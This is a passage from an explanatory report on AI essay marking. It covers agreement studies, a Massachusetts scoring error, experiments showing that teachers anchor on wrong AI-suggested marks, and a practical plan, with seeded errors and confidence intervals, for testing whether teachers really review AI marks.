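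The remaining error matters when there is a pass mark. With the pass mark at 600 points, the harshest of the cheap models wrongly failed 56 per cent of all the essays, judged against the human marks. After correction with 100 reference essays, it wrongly failed 10 per cent and wrongly passed 16 per cent, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. Running a model several times and averaging its marks made them steadier, but not as accurate as a second trained marker's.

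Some of this error probably comes from the human marks, which came from essay-correction websites and included only one score per essay. The models might also have done better if they had been allowed to write out their reasoning before scoring.

### Results that do not carry over

A Cambridge-led team had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments that 125 students had written for their degrees at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. The marking took place in March 2026, and these models are no longer the newest. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* announced the first results in May 2026, and *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller analysis of the same assignments in October.

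All three models squeezed the marks towards the middle. When human markers put two assignments 10 marks apart, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average. Corsi and colleagues combined the three models' marks and found that work with a human mark below 50 got about 12 marks too many, first-class work got about 12 too few, and work in the low 60s got nearly the right mark. Adding a fixed number of marks could correct a model's general harshness, but stretching the scale to undo the squeeze made the average error larger.

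The best kappa was 0.62 at Cambridge, close to that of the 50-essay example, but only 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. No model was best at every university. None of the 27 versions of the instructions that the researchers tried suited every model or every university. Supplying the full rubric did not improve any model's accuracy overall, and it made Gemini's worse.

In May, the researchers suspected that agreement varied because the universities' marks covered different ranges. In the October analysis, the mix of grades explained only about an eighth of the accuracy gap between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. Even within the same grade band, the models were less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan. The cause could be the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking, and the data cannot separate these possibilities. Corsi and colleagues conclude that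 each institution needs evidence from its own assessments, and new evidence whenever the model changes.

The models' shared errors are also a reason not to use one AI to check another. All three erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with the 19 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

Newer results are more favourable, at least for structured tasks. AlGhamdi's *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (November 2026) reports on Claude Opus 4.6 marking a handwritten computer-graphics exam in Saudi Arabia. On 20 papers, the model's total marks correlated at 0.97 with those of the course teacher, who was also the study's author. It was weakest on drawings. All three studies used the same model, so their results can be compared.

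| Work that Claude Opus 4.6 marked | Correlation with human marks | Average AI mark, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-graphics exam (AlGhamdi) | 0.97 | 3.4 per cent higher |
| Psychology assignments at three UK universities (Corsi and colleagues) | 0.43 to 0.63, by rank | 3.4 to 4.2 per cent lower |
| Brazilian practice essays (Sunkavalli) | 0.56 | 14.7 per cent lower |

Both the instructions and the work differed, so the table does not isolate the effect of the work on the marks. It still shows that any description of how harshly Claude Opus 4.6 marks needs to specify what it is marking.

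*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, November 2026) tested 15 models with downloadable weights on 631 German answers in economics and medicine. On 91 of 103 marking criteria, the best combination of model and prompt could replace one human marker without lowering the markers' agreement. This is a strong result, but it took a search through 523 prompt configurations, and a school that tries one model with one prompt may not do as well. The researchers still consider validation against human marks necessary.

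The pattern of errors can even reverse. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 on high-school students' short biology answers. The models were accurate on the best and worst answers and erred most on the half-right ones, which a second human expert marked without such difficulty. A teacher who had learned from the psychology results to distrust AI marks for very good and very bad work would be distrusting the marks these models got right most often.

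### Human markers disagree too

Supporters of AI marking can reply that all these comparisons treat human marks as correct, when human markers often disagree. Corsi and colleagues cite older research on UK psychology degrees in which correlations between first and second markers on compulsory units ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The best single model's rank correlation at Cambridge, 0.67, is within that range, and the best models at the other two universities fell just below the range.

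Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) report a much more extreme case in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. Five experienced markers at Durham University each marked 55 scripts of five short physics essays. Any two of them differed by an average of 6.84 marks out of 100, but the average correlation between their rankings was only 0.054, so knowing which scripts one marker preferred told you almost nothing about another's preferences. The marks were bunched together and came in steps of five, so small differences of opinion could reorder many scripts.

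Five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also marked the essays. Without examples, the average of their marks was about 13 marks away from the average human mark. With five marked example scripts, the gap shrank to 3.2, less than the typical gap between two human markers. But the correlation with the human ranking was still close to zero (0.034). The examples had brought the AI marks closer to where marks usually fall, but there was no sign that higher AI marks went to the essays the human markers thought better. A school that looked only at the gap might wrongly conclude that the AI marked better than its staff.

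If two teachers can't agree on the order of the essays in a reference set, their marks are weak evidence about a tool, whether it fails to match them or has a small average error. The school should clarify its mark scheme and have the teachers mark again before it tests any software. If they still disagree, it should probably stop giving much weight to any single mark on that task, whether it comes from a teacher or the software. Saying that an essay "deserves 15" only means that competent markers would settle on about 15.

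Where teachers agree with each other, their level of agreement is the standard for the tool. Physics questions with definite answers came closer to this. Three human markers agreed unanimously on 77 per cent of the school and textbook questions, and when the models were given the official solutions, their rank correlations with the human marks were between 0.82 and 0.89. The answers came from an older AI model, not from students, so classroom results could be worse. When given deliberately wrong solutions, the models often marked correct answers as wrong, which is a good reason to check the answer key before running the tool.

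Human inconsistency does not excuse the tool's errors, though. A harsh teacher affects her own classes, and a second marker may well be more generous, but a tool that undervalues strong essays does so in every class that uses it. The psychology results suggest that a second tool would often undervalue them too.

### What sampling missed in Massachusetts

In the summer of 2025, Massachusetts found that automated scoring had given wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on its state MCAS tests. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some students' scores did not match their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two.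 The third essay had scored 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

The state blamed a temporary technical issue, and its contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays. The teacher could catch the error because Massachusetts sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report problems.

The state already had people checking the computer's scores. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a computer gives the first score in grades 3 to 8, and trained people also score 10 per cent of the essays. In grade 10, a person scores every essay. If the 10 per cent sample was random, it should have included around 140 of the faulty essays. The state has not explained why these did not alert it to the problem. The checks may have mainly measured overall agreement, which 140 errors among some 75,000 sampled essays would barely change.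 A rule that sends an essay to a second person when the two scores differ by, say, three points or more would have flagged the zero if it was in the sample.

It also helped that the error was so large. An 11 that should have been a 15 is much harder to notice.

Rescoring requests in Texas show how hard it is to judge an automated scoring system from complaints. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that schools made 64,489 requests to rescore reading tests in spring 2026, and that the state raised more than 13,300 scores. A computer had given 58 per cent of those scores and people the other 42 per cent. People score only about a quarter of the answers, so their scores were over-represented among the corrections. This doesn't mean that people are worse markers, because the computer passes them the answers it scored with the least confidence.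 Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* found that the computer performed poorly on those answers, though every test question met the agency's criteria on a random sample.

KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) notes that the corrections amount to less than 0.5 per cent of all the open-ended reading answers. The share of wrong marks could be higher, since nobody rescored most of the other answers. A district pays $50 for each requested rescore that leaves the score unchanged, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), so districts have a reason to request rescores only for tests whose scores they expect to rise.

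## Whether teachers catch the AI's marking errors

A school can use a reference set to find out how often its marking tool is wrong, but not whether a teacher would notice. Most errors are less obvious than the zero in Massachusetts, and the teacher who might catch them has just seen the tool's score.

Goulas and colleagues describe their 2026 experiment in Greece as the first to test whether teachers spot and correct wrong marks that carry an AI label. It is still the best evidence on the question, though the label mattered less than headlines about the study suggest.

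### One wrong mark, two labels

The researchers recruited 1,339 teachers through school e-mail lists, regional school boards and professional forums, and gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own field, such as mathematics, science or Ancient Greek. The student's answer had five parts, and a list showed which parts were correct. The answer came with a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.

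About half the teachers, chosen at random, read that a colleague had given the 5, and the others read that an algorithmic grading system had. The researchers also randomised whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient. The student had four parts right and deserved 8 in the harsh version, and had one part right and deserved 2 in the lenient version.

Each teacher then entered the mark she thought the work deserved. The researchers called the distance between this mark and the fair mark, in either direction, the "grading fairness gap". A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected the error had a gap of 0.

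| Fair mark | Who had supposedly given the 5 | Average gap | Gap as a share of the original error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A colleague | 1.384 | 46 per cent |
| 8 | An algorithm | 1.584 | 53 per cent |
| 2 | A colleague | 1.930 | 64 per cent |
| 2 | An algorithm | 1.813 | 60 per cent |

When teachers thought an overly harsh mark came from an algorithm, they stayed further from the fair mark than when they thought it came from a colleague. The estimated difference was 0.300 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.104 to 0.496, p = 0.003), after adjusting for subject, county and teacher characteristics such as age, experience and usual leniency. That is 22 per cent of the 1.384-point gap between teachers' marks and the fair mark when the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's. Without adjustment, the difference was 0.200 points, or 14 per cent of that gap. The result held when the researchers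 moved the fair mark up or down by a point, and when they left out teachers who had overshot it.

The 22 per cent refers to an average distance, not to the share of teachers who missed the error or to a drop in the number who corrected it. The study does not report a detection rate, so a school cannot use it to work out what share of wrong marks its teachers would correct.

When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference (adjusted estimate −0.108 points, p = 0.685). The confidence interval runs from −0.627 to 0.412, so this result alone is compatible with no effect or with one as large as in the harsh version. However, the label's effect differed significantly between the harsh and generous versions in a combined analysis.

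### The pull of the first mark

The results for the colleague's label are more worrying. Teachers had a list showing that four of the five parts were right, but their final marks were still an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark in the harsh version and 1.9 points in the lenient one. Changing the label from colleague to algorithm added only 0.2 or 0.3 points to the gap in the harsh version and had no detectable effect in the lenient one.

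Suppose the same proportions applied to the essay that deserves 15 out of 20 and has a proposed mark of 11. The teacher would settle on about 13.2 if she believed a colleague had proposed the 11, and about 12.8 if she knew it came from software. The student would lose roughly two marks either way, and the AI label would account for less than half a mark of the loss.

When the algorithm's scores were lenient, teachers' marks were still an average of 1.8 points away from the fair level. Press coverage has tended to miss this. For example, Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, writes that teachers returned the lenient scores to their fair level.

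Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested mark, but every teacher saw a suggested 5, so there is no comparison group that marked the same work without a suggestion. Some of the gap probably reflects ordinary disagreement between teachers. Earlier in the survey, each teacher had marked a sample exercise in her field, and those marks had a standard deviation of more than two points out of ten, although some of that spread arose because the exercises differed. Some teachers may also have thought that work with only one correct part deserved a 3 or a 4 for effort.

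Teachers in the experiment left much of the error uncorrected, and they corrected somewhat less of it when harsh marks were labelled as coming from AI. The experiment cannot show how much of the remaining error came from seeing the wrong mark first.

### Which teachers deferred to the algorithm

In the harsh version, the AI label widened the gap by an estimated 0.463 points among teachers under 51, 0.442 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.486 among those who rated their own technological skills highly, and 0.533 among humanities teachers. The estimated effects were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those who rated their technological skills lower, and science and mathematics teachers.

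Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a news article from one researcher's university, presents younger, more educated and tech-confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. Goulas and colleagues are more careful in the journal article, warning that some of the confidence intervals overlap, including those for age. An effect that is significant in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ. This evidence does not justify choosing reviewers by age, but it gives schools some reason to doubt that confidence with technology makes someone good at checking it.

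The respondents were also older than Greek teachers in general (49 on average, compared with 40), and more of them had a doctorate (8 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent).

### Whether tools should look competent

To find out why the label mattered, the researchers asked teachers to rate the ability, responsibility, fairness and intentions of whoever had given the 5, and how understandable the reasoning was. A mediation analysis then estimated how much of the label's effect each rating accounted for. For each rating, it multiplied the label's effect on the rating by how strongly the rating predicted the gap.

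In the harsh version, the path through perceived ability accounted for 0.218 points, or 73 per cent of the total effect, and the path through responsibility for 0.143 points, or just under half. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so the two paths must overlap. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers let a strict algorithm's mark stand when they saw it as competent and accountable.

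This explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both versions, although the difference was smaller in the harsh one. If the AI label lowered the ability rating, the product can be positive only if lower ratings went with wider gaps, which is the opposite of what the explanation proposes. The researchers suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. That might explain why a harsh algorithm seems abler than a lenient one, but not why teachers would defer to a harsh algorithm more than to an equally harsh colleague.

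The order of the questions is another problem, because teachers rated the grader after choosing their own marks. Someone who had stayed close to the 5 might have rated the grader more highly to justify that choice. Other differences between teachers could also have affected both the ratings and the marks. The researchers treat the mediation results as suggestive.

They nevertheless recommend that AI tools "signal both competence and accountability", so that teachers examine AI advice as critically as advice from a person. This could backfire if their explanation is right, because perceived competence and responsibility were associated with more deference. If it is wrong, the experiment gives the recommendation no support. The experiment also didn't test the recommendation, since no teacher saw a tool that displayed its track record or credentials.

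Telling teachers where a tool fails, which a reference set can reveal, seems safer than telling them that it is generally good. The researchers also want teachers trained to recognise error patterns, which fits this approach better than their advice on signalling competence.

### How far the Greek result reaches

The experiment was a survey that took a median of about seven minutes. Each teacher marked one exercise, and no real student received the mark. Teachers with 120 real essays to mark have more at stake, are more tired, and learn what to expect from the tool as they go.

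The checklist also made the task unusually easy, since a teacher could work out the 8 by counting the correct parts. The researchers chose this design so that any remaining error would reflect reluctance to override the mark rather than difficulty judging the work. Essays are more ambiguous, which might make teachers rely more on the suggested mark or, as the researchers acknowledge, prompt them to judge more independently.

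Every suggested mark in the study was wrong, so the study does not show how often teachers would have changed a correct mark to a wrong one. A reviewer who changes every mark will catch every error, but she is no use as a check because she also changes the correct marks.

The study's public registration gives another reason for caution. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), registered in December, described a study with 600 participants in two groups, one for each label. The main outcome was how close teachers' marks came to the initial grader's. The registration does not mention harsh and lenient errors or the distance from a fair mark. The larger sample is a strength, but the most striking finding depends on a comparison the registration did not set out, so it needs replication.

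AI markers can also be too generous. AlGhamdi found an AI marker slightly generous with computer-graphics exams in two sessions a week apart, and cites earlier studies with the same tendency. In one, ChatGPT 3.5 gave marks that were on average 3.1 percentage points higher than those of human teachers. In another, GPT-5 gave calculus answers an average total of 7.89, while teaching assistants gave 7.35. The lenient half of the Greek experiment is the relevant one for generous tools. The AI label did no detectable harm there, but teachers left about 60 per cent of the error in place.

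### Checking 82 answers in 20 minutes

The Greek teachers had one exercise and as much time as they wanted. Faas and colleagues instead gave participants less than 15 seconds for each AI-graded answer. They ran four workshops in Germany with three participants each. The 12 participants were computer-science students, psychology doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher, all with experience of grading in their field.

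The researchers told participants to oversee the AI, but most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. "You still had to read everything", one psychologist complained. Participants said they felt frustrated, stressed, bored or useless. Some graded out of habit, because the pages looked like the exams they were used to marking. Others felt they owed it to the students to have a person assess each test.

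On reflection, all four groups preferred to check only some of the answers. They suggested looking at zeros, full marks and unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worse. One participant looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Another mainly checked answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt guilty about taking points away.

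Reviewers who like raising a failing student's mark to a pass but dislike lowering marks will probably leave more of the AI's overly generous marks uncorrected.

The participants then named four things they needed from an oversight system and sketched screens to provide them.

| What they needed | What they put on the screen |
|---|---|
| A clear role | No "accept" button for each answer; finding errors kept separate from fixing them |
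| Insight into the AI | Confidence scores, its grading policy, and highlights of the passages behind a mark |
| A meaningful contribution | Borderline fails in one place, progress bars for small goals, and encouraging comments for students |
| Contact with others | A "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with fellow reviewers; an AI they could discuss marks with |

Some of these ideas conflict with what schools need. Two groups dropped the "accept" button because it led them to regrade everything. That makes sense for homework if the teacher is on the loop, but for coursework in England JCQ requires a person to review every piece in full and decide the mark. Teachers may also check a friendlier AI less closely. One group wanted the AI to appear as a penguin that danced at good answers, but Faas and colleagues warn that human-like interaction can increase bias and over-reliance.

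The workshops were a design exercise, and the researchers did not report how many of the AI's errors the participants found. But the participants' frustration suggests that telling a teacher to "oversee" 120 essays is not enough. Unless the school tells her which essays to read and what to look for, she may try to mark all of them in the time allowed for checking, and neither mark nor check them well.

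### Which errors people miss, and who misses them

Actual detection rates have to come from studies outside the classroom. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues paid 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures on greenhouse-gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the "AI" answers themselves, so they controlled every error. They scored the workers' answers on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

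Whether workers caught an error depended most on its type. They caught 82 per cent of mistyped or invented figures, such as a number with two digits swapped, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules.

Marking errors include equivalents of both extremes. US teachers who piloted Colleague AI noticed when it scored a 10-point assessment out of 20, which is like a swapped digit. If the tool gives an essay an 11 without crediting its best inference, the error is more like a misapplied rule. Teachers know far more about essays than these workers knew about emissions reporting, so their detection rate should be higher than 31 per cent. But teachers catching obvious slips is little evidence that they also catch errors of judgement.

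Beck and colleagues also varied the effort that a correction required. Some workers only had to reject a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the right one. The extra work led the second group to reject fewer figures. They let more errors through but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy barely changed. Marking software puts the same pressure on teachers to agree with the AI if changing a mark takes more steps than approving it.

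A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Workers aged 35 or over let fewer errors through than those aged 18 to 34.

This loosely fits the Greek subgroup results, since younger people seemed more inclined to let the AI's errors stand in both studies. It is also compatible with Megalokonomou's comment to Dolan that the Greek teachers' distrust "didn't make them more vigilant", although the two seem to conflict, because a person can dislike the idea of AI marking and still defer to a particular mark. Beck and colleagues compared sceptics with enthusiasts on the same task, while the Greek experiment compared two labels among teachers who were mildly sceptical on average. Their average willingness to let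 AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5.

A school that has put its keenest AI user in charge of checking the marking tool might therefore ask a more sceptical colleague to check some of the same work. This would take little effort, but the evidence for it comes from people reading emissions tables rather than teachers checking marks.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

Training is the most popular remedy, but the evidence on short courses and warnings is mixed. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a text that explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly, and took about four minutes to read. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either the full text or only a short general introduction. The students then solved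 eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT, and half of those answers were wrong.

Across both groups, students accepted 52.1 per cent of the wrong answers. The rate was 48.7 per cent among those who had read the full text and 55.9 per cent among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But reading the full text made students reject more of ChatGPT's correct answers (36.8 per cent compared with 19.1 per cent), a statistically significant difference.

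The experiment had only 36 students, so it could have missed a useful reduction in over-reliance. Puppart and Aru also cite studies with the opposite result, including one from 2023 in which a five-minute text made participants less likely either to accept wrong advice or to reject right advice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that an AI-literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Some forms of training may therefore work, but none of these studies trained teachers to check marks.

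Simply telling people to be suspicious of the AI looks less promising. The German research centre TRR 318 describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with the help of AI advice that got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it. A teacher who doubts all 120 marks equally loses the time the AI saved her and may change marks that were right.

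Paying people to be accurate hasn't helped much either. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10 per cent, and found no meaningful effect. The bonus may have been too small, or the workers may already have been doing their best. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports on an experiment with a model that usually got the questions wrong. Payment raised participants' accuracy from 9 to 16 per cent, but people without AI reached 27 per cent. Motivation is one condition for effective oversight, but these results suggest it cannot make up for a badly designed task.

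Software companies often offer explanations of the AI's reasoning as a safeguard, but explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance, according to a review of earlier research in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026). A paragraph justifying the AI's mark may even make the mark more persuasive, particularly if the teacher reads the justification before the essay.

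Changing the order of work has better support. The same review lists two ways to do this, delaying the AI's recommendation and having people decide before they see it. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that steps designed to make people think before accepting AI advice can reduce over-reliance. In Puppart and Aru's own data, students who took longer over an answer were more likely to reject it, whether it was wrong or correct, so slowing people down also has a drawback. Human-first marking applies the same idea to essays and looks like the best option for marks that matter, but no published experiment has shown that it helps teachers catch an AI's marking errors.

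Other remedies are still proposals. Beck and colleagues suggest that some people judge whether the AI is right while others make the corrections, so that nobody can avoid work by agreeing with the AI. One of the German workshop groups suggested a similar division. In a school, a teacher could flag doubtful marks and pass the work to a colleague to mark afresh, if the school had enough staff. According to Monash Business School, Megalokonomou was still developing a course in August 2026 to show teachers when their own judgement is likely to go wrong.

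### Trials that have not reported

Two registered trials by members of the Greek team should fill some of these gaps. Neither registry entry lists results, and no paper from either trial appears to have come out by early December 2026.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned the earlier trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, in which about 1,500 school teachers would each grade several short pieces of work. For each piece, a teacher would see no AI suggestion, a suggested grade, or the same grade with some context and a one-sentence reason. Only some of the suggestions would be accurate. Unlike the Greek experiment, the trial therefore includes teachers who mark the same work without first seeing a suggested grade. It could also show whether a short explanation helps teachers tell good suggestions from bad ones or just makes them agree more. The researchers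 expected to finish in January 2026.

The other trial is larger and closer to real marking. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned for 3,000 teachers each to mark one authentic handwritten script. A third would work without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with a trained assistant that was consistently either "fair" or "harsh". The researchers would also vary the student's name on the script, to see whether AI reduces or increases any bias the name produces. The trial was due to end in July 2026.

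"The harsh assistant" will test whether the main Greek finding holds when teachers consult a working tool instead of reading a label. But neither trial includes a group of teachers who record their own mark before seeing the AI's, so even complete results would not show whether marking in that order catches more errors.

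## Testing whether teachers' review is real

A school cannot learn from experiments on other teachers how carefully its own staff review AI marks. It usually has a record of approvals. For example, Getting Smart's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Buzzword* describes a marking tool, CoGrader, that does not export grades to Google Classroom until the teacher clicks an approval button. Gabriel Adamante, one of CoGrader's founders, says the click shows everyone that the teacher has gone through the feedback. But a teacher can click without reading anything, as the first teacher with the 120 essays did.

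Asking teachers whether they review properly is not a much better test. Ofqual's *Review of Quality of Marking in Exams* (2014) surveyed 10,204 examiners and found that 96 per cent were confident that they marked accurately and reliably, but only about 85 per cent were confident of this for their exam board as a whole. Ofqual suggested that the gap may arise because examiners know little about the boards' quality checks, though some overconfidence in their own marking would also produce it.

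### Six measures and what they cost

Suppose five teachers in an English department each review AI marks for 120 essays a term. The hours below are based on assumed times of five minutes to mark an essay without writing comments and eight minutes to review one properly with the AI's mark and comments in view.

| Measure | What it shows | Cost to the department | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
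| System logs | Who approved which mark, and what the AI had proposed | About an hour | An approval looks the same whether or not the teacher read the essay |
| Time per script | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the essay | Almost nothing, given the logs | An open window counts as reading time |
| Override rate | How often teachers change the AI's marks, and in which direction | Almost nothing, given the logs | It depends on how many AI marks were wrong |
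| Blind re-marking of 60 essays | How many wrong marks remain after review | 6 hours, including third opinions | Two good markers can disagree |
| 40 seeded errors | The share of wrong marks that teachers correct | 15 hours, or 9 with a reference set | Obvious errors make the reviewers look good |
| Explaining a mark without the AI's comments | Whether the teacher can justify the mark from the essay | 2 to 3 hours | She can find her reasons afterwards |

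The six tests together take about 25 hours, or five hours per teacher. Careful AI-first marking might save each teacher four hours on a set of essays, so running all six tests would take more time than the tool saves on one set. A department that uses the tool every term could reasonably run all six once a year and only the quicker ones in between.

Time per script can reveal reviews that were too quick to be real, since nobody reads an essay in ten seconds. The department can also compare the time each teacher spends on her first 20 essays and her last 20, since a sharp fall suggests that the batch was too long. Beyond that, time is a poor measure of quality. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a redesigned screen helped participants find errors faster in the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. They also felt more confident, but their accuracy did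 not meaningfully improve. A school that judged such a screen by speed or by its teachers' confidence would overestimate how much it improved their review.

A colleague can test whether a teacher can explain a mark by giving her the essay and the mark scheme, without the AI's comments, and asking why the essay got a 12 and what would have earned it a 15. This is a poor test of whether she read the essay the first time, because she can read it now. It better reflects what happens when a parent asks about a mark, and rereading the essay may also show her that she would have given it a 15.

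### Why the override rate proves little

The easiest figure for a school to get is the override rate, the share of the AI's marks that reviewers change, but two reviewers with the same rate can review in very different ways.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Marks reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong AI marks | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong marks corrected | 40 | 50 |
| Right marks spoiled | 10 | 0 |
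| Marks changed | 50 | 50 |
| Override rate | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Detection rate | 40 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Wrong marks after review | 70 | 0 |

Reviewer A lets 60 wrong marks through and adds ten of her own. Reviewer B makes no mistakes. The override rate combines three quantities:

override rate = (share of AI marks that are wrong × detection rate) + (share that are right × share of right marks spoiled)

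For reviewer A this is 10 per cent × 40 per cent, plus 90 per cent × 1.1 per cent, which makes about 5 per cent. For reviewer B it is 5 per cent × 100 per cent, plus 95 per cent × 0 per cent, which also makes 5 per cent. A head of department who knows only the total cannot work out any of the parts. A reference set can provide an estimate of how many AI marks are wrong, but the other two rates remain unknown.

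Setting a target for overrides would make the override rate misleading, because a teacher who has to change 5 per cent of marks can change six of her 120 at random. A high rate doesn't prove that review is good either, and it may be a reason to stop using the tool. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, advises that a system needing frequent human intervention to work correctly should not be used until it is fixed.

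The reasons for overrides are more informative than the count. In its guidance *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, expects organisations to log each override and the reason for it. A note that the tool missed an inference in a student's fourth paragraph is decent evidence that someone read that paragraph. To avoid making approval the easier option, the department could ask for a one-line reason on a random tenth of all marks, changed or not.

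### Running the test over a term

Only about six of any 60 essays will have a wrong AI mark if the tool errs on one in ten, which is too few to measure how often teachers correct its errors. A seeded-error test gets round this by planting wrong marks in the queue. A 12-week term leaves enough time for it:

1. In weeks 1 and 2, the department agrees the rules with staff and picks a coordinator who is not reviewing marks this term. They write down what will count as a corrected mark and what result would make them change how they work.
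2. In weeks 3 and 4, the coordinator takes 40 essays from earlier years, on a similar task, whose marks two teachers have agreed. She attaches a wrong AI mark to each, with comments to match.
3. From week 5 to week 9, she slips eight of these essays into each teacher's queue, spread over several batches. The teachers review everything as usual.
4. In week 10, colleagues re-mark a random 60 of the term's ordinary essays without seeing the AI's mark or the first teacher's. Each teacher also explains one or two of her marks.
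5. In weeks 11 and 12, the coordinator tells everyone which essays were planted, and the department discusses what people missed and why.

The names have to come off every essay in the queue, or the eight without names will stand out. Nobody should review an essay whose agreed mark she helped to set. In week 10, the teachers re-mark their colleagues' essays unaided, which also tests how they decide without the system's help, as EDPS recommends doing from time to time.

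The wrong marks should resemble the tool's real mistakes, and the easiest source is the list of errors from the reference set. Beck and colleagues found that people catch typing slips far more often than misapplied rules, so the choice of errors can decide the result. A coordinator who plants marks of 25 out of 20 will get a detection rate close to 100 per cent without learning whether teachers catch the mistakes the tool really makes.

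Half the planted marks should be too harsh and half too generous. Teachers may be reluctant to lower marks, as some of the German workshop participants were, and a department that planted only harsh marks would not detect this reluctance.

The test needs a careful definition of a correction. Suppose the agreed mark is 15, the planted mark is 11 and the teacher gives 12. The exam board AQA commonly allows examiners to be up to three marks out on a question worth 13 to 20, so by that standard the 12 is acceptable, even though the teacher barely moved from the wrong mark. A tolerance of one mark would count the 12 as a miss, but it would also count some honest differences of opinion as misses, so the coordinator should choose essays on which the two original markers were close. Recording how far the teacher moved, as well as whether her mark was within the tolerance, preserves the difference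 between a 12 and a 13, which either tolerance would treat the same.

To measure spoiled marks, the department can use the re-marked sample to see how often a teacher changed a mark that two other people would have left alone.

### Counting the errors that teachers catch

Suppose the five teachers correct 26 of the 40 planted errors. Their detection rate is 26 ÷ 40, or 65 per cent. Another 40 essays would have given a somewhat different figure, so the department needs a range as well. For small samples, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

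(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the detection rate (0.65), n is the number of planted errors (40) and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval runs from about 50 to 78 per cent. The true uncertainty is a little larger, because the formula treats the 40 reviews as independent, but only five people did them.

The range is wide but still useful. If the tool gets 60 of the term's 600 ordinary marks wrong and teachers catch 65 per cent of those errors, 21 wrong marks reach students. At the ends of the interval, the number would be about 13 or 30. Even the top of the range is below 80 per cent, so if the department had decided beforehand that it wanted teachers to catch at least that share of errors before it relied on AI-first marking for term grades, it now has fairly clear evidence that they don't.

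Results for subgroups are much less reliable. Suppose the teachers caught 16 of the 20 harsh errors and 10 of the 20 generous ones. If they were equally good at catching both, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about one time in ten. The gap is still a reason to plant more generous errors next term. It also affects the overall detection rate if the tool's real errors are not evenly split. If 80 per cent of them were generous, the same two detection rates would average 56 per cent instead of 65.

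For one teacher the numbers say almost nothing.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95 per cent interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (one teacher) | 5 | 31 to 86 per cent |
| 20 | 13 | 43 to 82 per cent |
| 40 | 26 | 50 to 78 per cent |
| 60 | 39 | 52 to 76 per cent |
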